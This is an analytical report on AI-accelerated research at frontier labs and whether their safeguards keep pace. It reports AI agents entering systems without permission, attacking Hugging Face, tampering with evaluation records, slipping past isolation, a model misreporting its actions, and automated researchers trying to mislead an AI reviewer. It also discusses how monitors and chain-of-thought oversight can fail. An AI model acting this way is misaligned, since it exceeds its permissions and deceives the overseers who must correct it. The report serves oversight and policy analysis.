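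The finding surprised some experts. METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi. Most of the METR staff on the project changed their minds after reviewing Anthropic's internal data. This suggests that outsiders without such data could miss an acceleration for a long time.

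METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It roughly estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace and the contributions simply add up, AI supplied 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the company would be progressing at 1.18 times its old pace, so its actual pace would be about 1.6 times what it would be now without AI. Anthropic's policy calls for a comparison with the pace expected without AI as well as with past progress, so whether the company has met the threshold could depend on which baseline is used.

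Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She wrote this in November, so she does not contradict her colleagues who doubted that the company crossed it by 15 July.

### The warning to investors

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it revised one paragraph of its prospectus twice in about two weeks. Zinner compares the three versions:

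- **26 October.** Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards.
- **2 November.** It added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards. The amended prospectus also warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold.
- **10 November.** It announced that it had met the threshold. It removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, but kept the admission that it had noticed acceleration late.

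The October warning alone was weak evidence of a problem, because companies list many possible risks in their prospectuses, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The November admission is much stronger evidence because it describes something that had already happened. Anthropic has direct access to its own data and had specifically promised to watch for acceleration, yet it didn't notice an acceleration while it was happening.

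Anthropic had apparently reached the opposite conclusion a day before the announcement. It wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model did not seem close to being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers.

The two statements are compatible because the system card covers one model and the prospectus covers the pace of research across the company. But someone who read only the card could easily have concluded that Anthropic was still below the threshold. Zinner, writing on 12 November, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so the news was available mainly to people who read financial filings.

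### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic based its announcement that it had met the threshold on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The phrase "observe or expect" in its policy allows this.

The rule makes sense because, as Anthropic said in the prospectus, much of its evidence is "derived from lagging indicators", which change only after the thing they measure. By the time a new model scores higher on a benchmark, the research behind it is over, and work on its successors may be well under way.

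Detecting an acceleration can take a long time even with good data. As an invented example, suppose a company's models normally gain 10 points a year on an index, and the pace suddenly doubles. The scores pull ahead of the old trend by about 0.83 points a month. If a single score can be off by 2 points, the company might wait for a gap of 4 points before trusting the change. That takes 4.8 months, during which the company makes progress that would have taken 9.6 months at the old pace. Writing and publishing a report adds to the delay.

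A forecast can avoid this delay, but it can also be wrong. If Anthropic declares the threshold met too early, it spends money and effort on safeguards sooner than it needed to. If it declares too late, it may do dangerous research without them. If being late is four times as bad as being early, the company should declare the threshold met once 4*p* > 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of a doubling, or when *p* is above 20%. The phrase "observe or expect" sets no minimum probability, so Anthropic has wide discretion over when to declare a doubling.

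Outsiders cannot judge how well Anthropic used that discretion this time. Anthropic has not told investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not describe them because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that what drives the speedup is commercially sensitive, and that revealing it could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

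That is a real danger, and it justifies keeping research methods secret, but it is a weaker reason to withhold forecasts. A dated prediction of an index score would reveal something about Anthropic's plans, but not how it intended to reach that score. Anthropic could also publish old forecasts once the models exist, so that outsiders could check how accurate its forecasts tend to be. Even with full disclosure, people could still disagree about what the evidence shows, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

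According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, along with new safety and security measures. The company told investors on 10 November that it was still assessing the data and working out the implications of meeting the threshold. On 30 November, Amodei announced the 14-day waiting period and the delay to pretraining.

The waiting period may be a response to the threshold, though Anthropic's policy did not require it. The threshold cannot explain the delay to pretraining, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the October prospectus. The company had evidently become worried enough to slow part of its work before it formally declared that anything had changed. Its caution in this case is reassuring, but the declaration was a poor guide to when the company would act.

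### How OpenAI and Google would notice

OpenAI's late indicator for its Critical level is a fivefold speed-up, which is much easier to detect than a doubling but comes later. In the index example, scores would gain 3.3 points a month on the old trend and be 4 points above it in about five weeks. By then, models would have made six months of progress at the old pace. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm the change, models would have made 15 months of such progress.

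For earlier warning, OpenAI would have to rely on its other indicator, a superhuman research agent. OpenAI's published figures on its agents are more relevant to this indicator than anything Anthropic published in February, because they come from real research tasks and show where the agents still fail. The figures could show that automation is advancing before it shows up in finished models, but not how long OpenAI now needs to produce a generational improvement.

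The most direct public evidence on OpenAI's High level is the company's internal poll of 28 researchers. Like Anthropic's surveys, the poll is small and relies on people's impressions. A better test would randomly assign research tasks to be done with or without the newest model and compare the results, as METR did with programmers in 2025.

Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to Anthropic's. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework describes a level at which AI has sped up progress substantially compared with 2020 to 2024, for example by doubling its pace. A fixed historical period is a clearer baseline than a guess about how fast the company would move without AI, but it becomes less informative as computing power and staff grow for reasons unrelated to AI. As worded, the level can be reached only after the acceleration has happened, whereas Anthropic can act on a forecast.

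Google DeepMind runs tests with "alert thresholds" set below the capability levels it considers dangerous, which gives it some warning. These tests measure what a model can do, so they have the same problem Anthropic ran into in February, when Opus 4.6 scored near the top of its research tests while progress still looked steady. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic. Logan Kilpatrick said in September that Google was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, but he gave no rate that anyone could compare with a threshold.

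## Whether safeguards keep pace with the systems they guard

Noticing an acceleration early does little good if the necessary safeguards are not ready. When Anthropic declared its threshold met on 10 November 2026, some of its safeguards were still unfinished. In the 19 October version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic planned to be recording and searching all its critical development work by 1 January 2027, and to finish most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July. It thought Claude might automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027", and expected to have met most of its goals by then. The declaration came 52 days before the first of these target dates and nearly eight months before the second.

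### The incidents of 2026

Several times in 2026, AI developers' own agents entered computer systems they had no permission to use. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability set up unauthorised channels among themselves, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and attacked Hugging Face, according to Yeniçağ's *Devlerden yapay zekaya "acil" fren çağrısı*. The agents divided the work and tampered with records of the evaluation. Claude models entered the live systems of outside organisations without permission in three incidents.

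At the time, OpenAI monitored its staff's use of frontier models and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but not every run in which a model used tools. It also concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, and regularly has its strongest models try to break out of its research systems.

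In August OpenAI announced stricter isolation from the internet. In September another of its agents got past the restrictions and queried a public chatbot. That was far less serious than attacking a company, but it happened while OpenAI was strengthening this kind of barrier.

OpenAI found a different weakness when it tried out a model built for long tasks internally and had to pause its use after several incidents. The company found that a monitor must check where a whole sequence of actions is leading, as well as whether each action is allowed. For example, an agent that is allowed to read a confidential file and to send messages could still do harm by combining the two.

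InfoCom reports that OpenAI does not link the Hugging Face attack to self-improvement, but treats it as a warning of dangers that could grow without strong safeguards. The incidents show that barriers can fail against today's agents, but not how often, because no one can count unnoticed failures.

### Recording and reviewing all the work

Under its "eyes on everything" plan, Anthropic would log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs. This should make it hard for any person or AI to steal a model or secretly interfere with its training. Anthropic already monitors work on its main internal platform, and the plan would extend that monitoring to other work.

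The plan fails if the records are incomplete or false, and both problems occurred in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had not been monitoring everything, and the agents altered some of the evidence. Agents must therefore be unable to tamper with the system that records their work.

Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and abandoned roadmap goals, describes a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular model. The company now digitally signs all text its models produce internally so that it can detect substitutions. So far the system has caught one rare and harmless glitch. This is good evidence that signing works at scale, but nobody has yet reported how it performs against an attacker. A signature also proves only where an output came from, so the output of a model that has learned bad goals would still carry a valid signature.

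Even complete and genuine records may be too hard for people to follow. OpenAI warned in September that people could lose practical control of AI development if they had to oversee research they no longer understood.

### Human approval of research decisions

Requiring a person's approval can stop a dangerous plan before anyone carries it out, and it makes somebody responsible for the decision. This is still practical for the largest decisions because there are few of them. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* outlines OpenAI's September guidelines for large training runs, which call for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The guidelines also include "pre-mortems", in which staff state their objections in advance. Zvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff, so that the power to block a run is not confined to one level of management.

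Some evidence suggests that people add little to the many decisions involved in day-to-day research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran AI agents on safety research problems 60 times. Half the runs started from an experienced researcher's idea, and in the other half the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well.

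The experiment measured whether people's ideas raised a score. A person who approves research may also reject a plan that would score well, for reasons the score doesn't measure. A company that saw only this result might still drop the human step as a waste of time. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* predicts that developers will drop it once the person no longer contributes anything, because keeping it would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

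An approver has to understand the plan they are approving. If they see only a summary written by the agent requesting approval, they are relying on that agent's honesty. People still step in during many of the longer tasks that OpenAI's agents complete.

### Monitoring models' written reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a reasoning model's written steps for bad intentions, is meant to catch a harmful plan before the model acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which researchers at Anthropic, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence endorsed, recommended investing in this method alongside other safeguards but warned that it might be fragile.

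OpenAI's current system monitors both the model's written steps and the activity inside the network. Small detectors inspect the network every time the model produces a token. They pass anything worrying to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the whole sequence of events. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity.

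Under these August rules, an agent could keep working for an hour after the system detected a problem. A response within an hour may be fast enough to stop an agent from slowly corrupting a dataset, but much too slow to stop a break-in. OpenAI has since added an automatic stop for training work in which a model reaches the internet.

Some of the evidence on written reasoning is reassuring. A model hiding a plan would have to control what it wrote while still thinking well enough to carry the plan out. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that the models it tested were bad at this. OpenAI also tests how easily monitors can read its models. It has published results for models from o1 to GPT-5.4 and released much of the test material for other developers to use.

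Monitoring a model's written reasoning can become less reliable by accident. During some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, AI graders whose scores affected the reward could see this reasoning. That risks teaching a model to make its reasoning look innocent, whatever its intentions. The nonprofit Redwood Research examined the episode in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found no clear damage. The episode still matters because OpenAI made the mistake despite knowing the danger and having a policy against such grading.

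A longer-term problem is that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, even as the need for monitoring grows. OpenAI, whose strongest models in 2026 belonged to the GPT-6 Astra series, has found this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The finding fits Pachocki's account of why OpenAI can rely less and less on models' written reasoning. Detectors that inspect a model's internal activity could make up for some of the loss, but only if they recognise signs of behaviour nobody has seen before.

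### Assessing alignment before internal use

Before a model gets wide access to a company's systems, an alignment assessment should reveal whether it deceives people, exceeds its instructions or sabotages work. Assessors put the model in invented situations and grade its behaviour. They may also study the model's inner workings, and test their own methods on "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately given bad goals.

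The best recent example of an assessment changing a decision is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled in September. Internal tests found that the model, which followed GPT-6 Astra by less than a month, was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission and to use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

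That decision concerned public release, but for automated research, the start of use by a company's own staff matters more. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment. Anthropic's looser rule, set out in its roadmap, allowed the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve temporary internal use before an audit was complete, and said that the officer "can (and usually will)" do so. The audit then had to follow within "a reasonable period of time", which Anthropic did not define. A model could therefore start helping to build its successor before its own audit was complete.

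Anthropic retired the goal containing this rule on 19 October, while it considers which alignment goals would be most effective. It still publishes alignment assessments and says all the recent ones draw on studies of models' inner workings. It had also tested its arguments on model organisms, though less extensively than intended.

Anthropic had also checked samples of its training data for anything that conflicted with the document defining Claude's character. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later rerun again found nothing. The data may have been clean, or the check may have been insensitive. To tell the difference, Anthropic could plant bad examples in the data and see how many the check found.

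Tests also fail if a model behaves well only while it thinks someone is testing it, which is why Astra's good behaviour was hard to interpret. A short test may miss behaviour that appears only during a long task, so OpenAI now bases some evaluations on failures that occurred in real use. According to OpenAI, models that improved on these evaluations also behaved more safely in practice.

### Protecting the weights

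A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up its neural network, can run the model without its developer's monitoring or restrictions. An attacker who alters the weights could make the model work against the developer, and if that model does research, the damage could spread to its successors.

Protecting model weights mostly means limiting who and what can reach them. Anthropic has built a small prototype of a research system cut off from other networks, mainly to find out how much isolation would reduce productivity. In May it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it planned to start running models in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototype did not include physical security to match its network isolation, and Anthropic had postponed the project's first deadline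 by more than four months to work on more urgent improvements.

Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues during the delay to its next model, which almost certainly made the company safer. But the total does not show how serious the issues were or how many remain, and it implies that Anthropic had been running powerful agents on systems with thousands of faults.

A second search could show roughly how many issues remain. Suppose an independent team found 1,000 issues in the original systems and 900 of them were already on Anthropic's list. The list would then contain about 90% of all the issues, so the original total would be about 20,000 and about 2,000 would remain. This estimate of the remaining issues would be too low if both teams tended to find the same easy ones.

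### Safety cases before large training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). They are valuable because they require the developer to show that a model is safe enough, rather than requiring others to prove it dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to training as well as release.

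In September, OpenAI proposed writing safety cases before it trains new frontier models. Its guidelines cover:

- how the company will align the model, measure its alignment and detect attempts to game the tests
- how it will contain and monitor the model
- who approves the run, and how staff can object
- when it will pause or undo a run
- how it will investigate misbehaviour and disclose it afterwards

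OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings surprises. By 18 November it said it had introduced them, but there is little public evidence yet of how demanding they are.

The argument is especially difficult to make before a training run, because the model does not exist yet and nobody can test it. The company has to reason from smaller runs and earlier models, as OpenAI did in August when it held back its largest run to study smaller ones first. This method works if the new model is much like the old ones, but fails if a dangerous ability appears only at the larger scale.

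*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sketches a full safety argument for an AI research agent that could sabotage a company's work, for example by reporting false results. Developers would train the agent through debates in which an equally capable AI pointed out flaws in its answers, and would keep training it during use so that it stayed honest. The argument rests on four main claims. A reviewer who was 95% sure of each, with unrelated doubts, would be only about 81% sure that all four were true. A false claim wouldn't necessarily lead to a catastrophe, but the argument would no longer rule one out.

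Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, and that a complete one could run to hundreds of pages. Even a long safety case may miss the most dangerous possibility because its writers never considered it. Zvi raises this objection to OpenAI's list. He thinks carrying out everything on it would be a great improvement, but would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it, so that the company does not assume an AI has good intentions just because it was contained.

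### AI that does alignment research

Developers hope that AI will speed up work on these safeguards as much as it speeds up everything else. Chen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that it can, at least for problems that are easy to measure. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated alignment researchers, and set them to reduce ten faults in other models:

- agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs
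- giving in to jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deceiving people
- making claims that a source does not support
- showing social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared what they had learned before trying again.

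For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

It then took the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, for example, a method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on one and 20% on the other would score 40%. A method that failed to improve even one of the benchmarks would score zero, regardless of its results on the others, which made it hard to do well by fixing only one symptom. The program also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

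For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and each of the agents' results was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. But an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so a company can afford many attempts.

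In another experiment, a weaker model worked on a stronger one, which is closer to how a developer might align a successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The training used only about 2,400 examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training. The audit also covered only the ten faults.

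Anthropic reports similar progress in finding jailbreaks. Its automated system attacked three generations of the classifiers that block dangerous biological questions, using eight questions from a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The system took one or two days, while the outsiders took weeks or months. Finding weaknesses faster helps a defender that can fix them equally fast, but an attacker could build a similar system.

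All these successes involved tasks with a clear score. An agent cannot work towards a benchmark for a fault that nobody has discovered. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment research may fall behind because serious faults take longer to observe. One chip can test up to 48 methods a day if each attempt takes half an hour, but about two a week if a fault appears only after the model has worked for three days. Capability research would advance faster wherever its results were quicker to check.

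The automated researchers also cheated. Monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods they tried, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer about what it was doing. None of the cheats became a reported result. The true number may be higher, since the monitors may have missed some. Chen and colleagues also caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

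### When agents produce more than people can check

Chen and colleagues had their agents write papers partly because the agents produced far more methods than people could check by repeating the experiments. A company faces the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose, in an invented example, that a company's agents complete 40,000 pieces of work a week, each of which takes half an hour to check properly. Its 200 reviewers each spend 20 hours a week checking, for a total of 4,000 hours. The agents' output doubles every six months, while the number of reviewers stays the same.

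| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of work per week | 40,000 | 160,000 | 640,000 |
| Hours needed to check them all | 20,000 | 80,000 | 320,000 |
| Share that reviewers can check properly | 20% | 5% | 1.25% |
| Time per piece if they look at everything | 6 minutes | 90 seconds | 22 seconds |

If the company insists that a person approve everything, the approval soon becomes a formality, because nobody can judge a complicated experiment in 22 seconds. Checking a random sample properly would be better. With a 5% sample, reviewers who always recognise sabotage have a 64% chance of catching an agent that sabotages 20 pieces of work, but only a 5% chance of catching one that does it once. Sampling is therefore likely to miss a rare act of sabotage, which could be enough to corrupt the next model.

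The companies' answer is to have AI review AI's work. In the example, after one year, an AI reviewer could read all 160,000 pieces of work produced each week. If it flagged 1%, people would need 800 hours to check those 1,600 pieces, leaving plenty of time for other reviews. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and considers this crucial to improving safeguards along with capabilities.

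People would then be trusting the AI reviewer's judgment about the other 158,400 pieces of work. They could test that judgment by checking a random sample of the work it had passed. If they checked 300 pieces and found no faults, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were faulty, which could still mean more than 1,500 faulty pieces. To lower that limit to about 16, they would have to check 30,000 pieces and again find no faults, which would take 15,000 hours.

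Adding another AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of faults would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but still 10% if they always missed the same ones. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cases of cheating. It caught agents running on the same model, so a model does not always overlook cheating by its own copies. But a weakness shared by all the copies could have passed every check. Using models from different developers would reduce this risk, though perhaps not by much if they were trained on similar data.

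Human checking can remain meaningful if people stop trying to approve everything. They could concentrate on the few largest decisions, such as whether to start a training run, and spend much of their remaining time planting faults to see what the AI reviewers miss. A company could then measure how often the reviewers fail instead of assuming it, at least for faults that people know how to invent. The measured rate would be a less reliable guide to how the reviewers would handle a model much more capable than the people testing them.

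## How money and competition bear on the promises

Safeguards use reviewers' hours, weeks of testing and chips to run monitors, all of which a developer could otherwise use to get ahead of competitors. The best public record of what a developer gains by hurrying is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares.

### Why automating research pays

Anthropic explained the business logic most plainly in a video for prospective investors, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed on his blog. In it, co-founder Tom Brown described "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a developer train an equally good model with less computing power. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that would have needed 100 units of computing power needs only 25. Multipliers compound, so a twofold and a threefold discovery together reduce the computing power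 needed sixfold.

These discoveries are valuable because chips cost so much. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $518 billion on computing over ten years, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, which relays a Reuters report on the prospectus. If one discovery made all of that computing 20% more productive, it would be worth the same as about $104 billion of extra computing. Most discoveries help with only part of the work, but even a tenth of that $104 billion would pay for a great deal of research by AI agents.

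Brown told investors that multipliers give Anthropic an advantage "that's hard to replicate", and that the company expects to find them faster as it approaches recursive self-improvement. If one company makes ten discoveries a year and its rival makes five, and each discovery multiplies what a company gets from a chip by 1.2, the first company will get about 2.5 times as much from each chip as its rival after one year and about 6.2 times as much after two. A company that expects this has a strong reason to automate its research early.

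Rivals hire each other's staff, copy published methods and rediscover secret ones. The leading American developers have stayed within a few months of one another, which suggests that advantages have leaked or that rivals have matched them. Automated research could widen the gap if it produced discoveries faster than rivals could copy them.

Automation also saves time on engineering. Anthropic once needed dozens of engineers and months of work to run its models on a new make of chip. This year, Brown said, Claude Mythos did this for AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. Brown was promoting the company's own product in a sales pitch, but this is the kind of well-defined task that agents do best.

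Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Brown's pitch supports the first point, though he made the milder claim that an advantage could grow faster. OpenAI's chief scientist has made much the same argument as the second point about his own company, writing that it has no other way to stay at the frontier.

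OpenAI also uses agents heavily in its research. Its median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day in October at list prices, which comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days. The work costs OpenAI less than that, but the company could have sold the same computing power to customers. Google has more money to spend than OpenAI or Anthropic. In June it announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that Anthropic's lead could be "fleeting" partly for that reason.

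### What waiting costs Anthropic

Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Between April and June it made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in at least six quarters, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Its net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but about $72.4 billion of that came from accounting changes in the value of its notes and other financing, not from spending. Revenue rose another 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion.

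Alongside this income, Anthropic has promised to pay very large sums for computing. Published totals range from the $518 billion that Reuters reported to more than $800 billion, depending on which contracts they include. About 80% of the $518 billion is due under contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel, or must pay for whether or not it uses the chips. One agreement is with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the terms, under which Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December. That is more than half of what it earned per month, on average, in the third quarter.

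These bills continue when a training run stops, but the developer can use the chips to serve customers or run other research, as OpenAI did in August. The larger cost of a delay is the business that a better model would have brought in. For a rough upper limit, suppose that all of Anthropic's growth depended on new models and continued at 45% a quarter. A six-week delay would then lower its revenue in every later quarter by about 16%, or about $2.7 billion at the scale of the third quarter. The real figure is probably much smaller, since customers are still finding new uses for the models they already have.

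A waiting period like the one Anthropic has adopted slows the company's research somewhat, but it costs less than this because the company can sell a new model while its own researchers wait to use it.

Anthropic can afford delays of a few weeks or months because it has about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count. A delay of several years would be harder to afford, because it has roughly $414 billion in unavoidable payments, about three times its cash. Anthropic needs to keep growing or raise more money to make those payments, and it warns investors that it may need more financing "sooner than expected".

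Customers can also leave. Many of Anthropic's large clients have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and five customers supplied a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter partly because customers disliked several of its Claude Opus models while Astra impressed them. If he is right, falling behind for even one quarter visibly hurts a company's business. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that September, soon after Astra came out.

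### Who can press for speed

Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public when it urged a coordinated pause in June. Gizmodo's *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development* suggested that the company had probably hedged its language because of future shareholders, and claimed that the law would soon require the company to act in those shareholders' best interests.

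Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form of company under Delaware law. It states on the cover of its prospectus that it must "balance" shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The law therefore allows its directors to choose a delay that costs shareholders money.

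Outside shareholders cannot vote Anthropic's directors out. The Long-Term Benefit Trust will elect a majority of the board, and a company owned by seven of the founders will hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Any four of the seven control that share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Anthropic warns that ordinary buyers of its shares cannot change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* concludes that this structure insulates Anthropic from investor pressure.

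It insulates the company from investors' votes, but not from their effect on the share price. If the price falls, Anthropic has to sell a larger share of itself to raise the money its contracts require. Employees who hold shares also lose money and may leave for a rival. Going by the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder holds about 240 million shares and planned to sell only about 1.4% of them in the offering. The founders are free to choose safety over profit, but they would lose some of their own money by doing so.

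### A race between two companies

An example with invented numbers shows why two companies might both hurry when neither wants to. Each is about to finish a model that will speed up its research, and can either hold it back for 60 days or use it at once. If both hold back, each expects to earn $10 billion. If only one uses its model at once, it takes $6 billion of business from the other. Each company that uses its model at once also raises the chance of a disaster, which lowers both companies' expected earnings by $2 billion each.

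| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 14 |
| **A goes ahead** | A earns 14, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If B holds back, A earns $14 billion by going ahead and $10 billion by holding back. If B goes ahead, A earns $6 billion by going ahead and $2 billion by holding back. A therefore earns $4 billion more by going ahead in either case, and the same is true for B. So both go ahead and earn $6 billion each, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had held back.

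This situation is harsher than the Trust situation in the Leuven model, in which a company would pause if it were confident that its rival would pause too. Here, A does best by going ahead even when it is certain that B will wait. Public statements of goodwill can solve the Trust problem, but they change nothing here unless they also change what each company stands to gain or lose.

The result depends on how the $6 billion of business compares with the $2 billion of danger. A company that put its own share of the danger above $6 billion would hold back whatever its rival did. But each company counts only its own share, and most of the people a disaster would harm own neither company. The numbers in the table would therefore be the same even if each decision to go ahead also cost the public $50 billion on average.

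Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the only effect would be to change who leads. This is the reasoning of a developer whose rival goes ahead. The newsletter Memorandum calls the logic coherent and adds that every participant in every arms race has used it.

### More rivals, and what they know of one another

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the race more fully in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

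What the teams choose depends on three things besides their skill: the number of teams, *n*; how much each minds another team's safe victory, which the paper calls enmity, *e*; and how far skill can vary compared with safety, *μ*. When no team knows even its own skill, each does best by choosing

*s* = *μ*/(*ne*)

up to a maximum of 1. More rivals and more enmity therefore mean less safety. If skill varies a great deal, cutting corners rarely changes who wins, and the teams can afford to be careful.

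When *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Two teams would then each choose a safety of 0.5, so the chance of disaster would be 50%. Five teams would each choose 0.2, for an 80% chance. If the two teams minded losing only half as much, both would choose full safety.

With the same values as before, disaster becomes more likely if every team knows everyone's skill, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found surprising. The leader can then be only as safe as its lead over the next team allows, because any more safety would let that team win. With two teams, the average gap in skill is one third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. With five teams, it rises from 80% to 83%.

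The percentages depend on simple assumptions, including a single winner who takes everything, and shouldn't be applied to real companies, but the mechanisms are more useful. A company that learns its rival is only weeks behind has a new reason to skip a test. By that logic, publishing how fast a company's research is accelerating could intensify the race, which is a drawback of the transparency that METR and others have asked for. In the model, though, teams learn about one another's skill and can't make agreements. Information about how carefully a rival is behaving has a different effect, because companies can't keep to a joint delay unless they can check that their rivals are keeping to it too.

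Enmity between AI companies is harder to judge. Google and SpaceXAI compete with Anthropic but also sell it computing power, under agreements worth up to $114.5 billion and $120.5 billion. Nearly half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through Google's and Amazon's cloud services. These suppliers would share in Anthropic's success, so they should mind losing to it less than a company that only competed with it would. They also earn more when Anthropic buys more chips, so they have little reason to want it to slow down.

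### When the delay is shared or required

A shared delay removes most of the commercial cost, because customers have no faster rival to turn to. In the two-company example, each company that holds back earns 10 instead of 2. But it is difficult to stop one of them from cheating.

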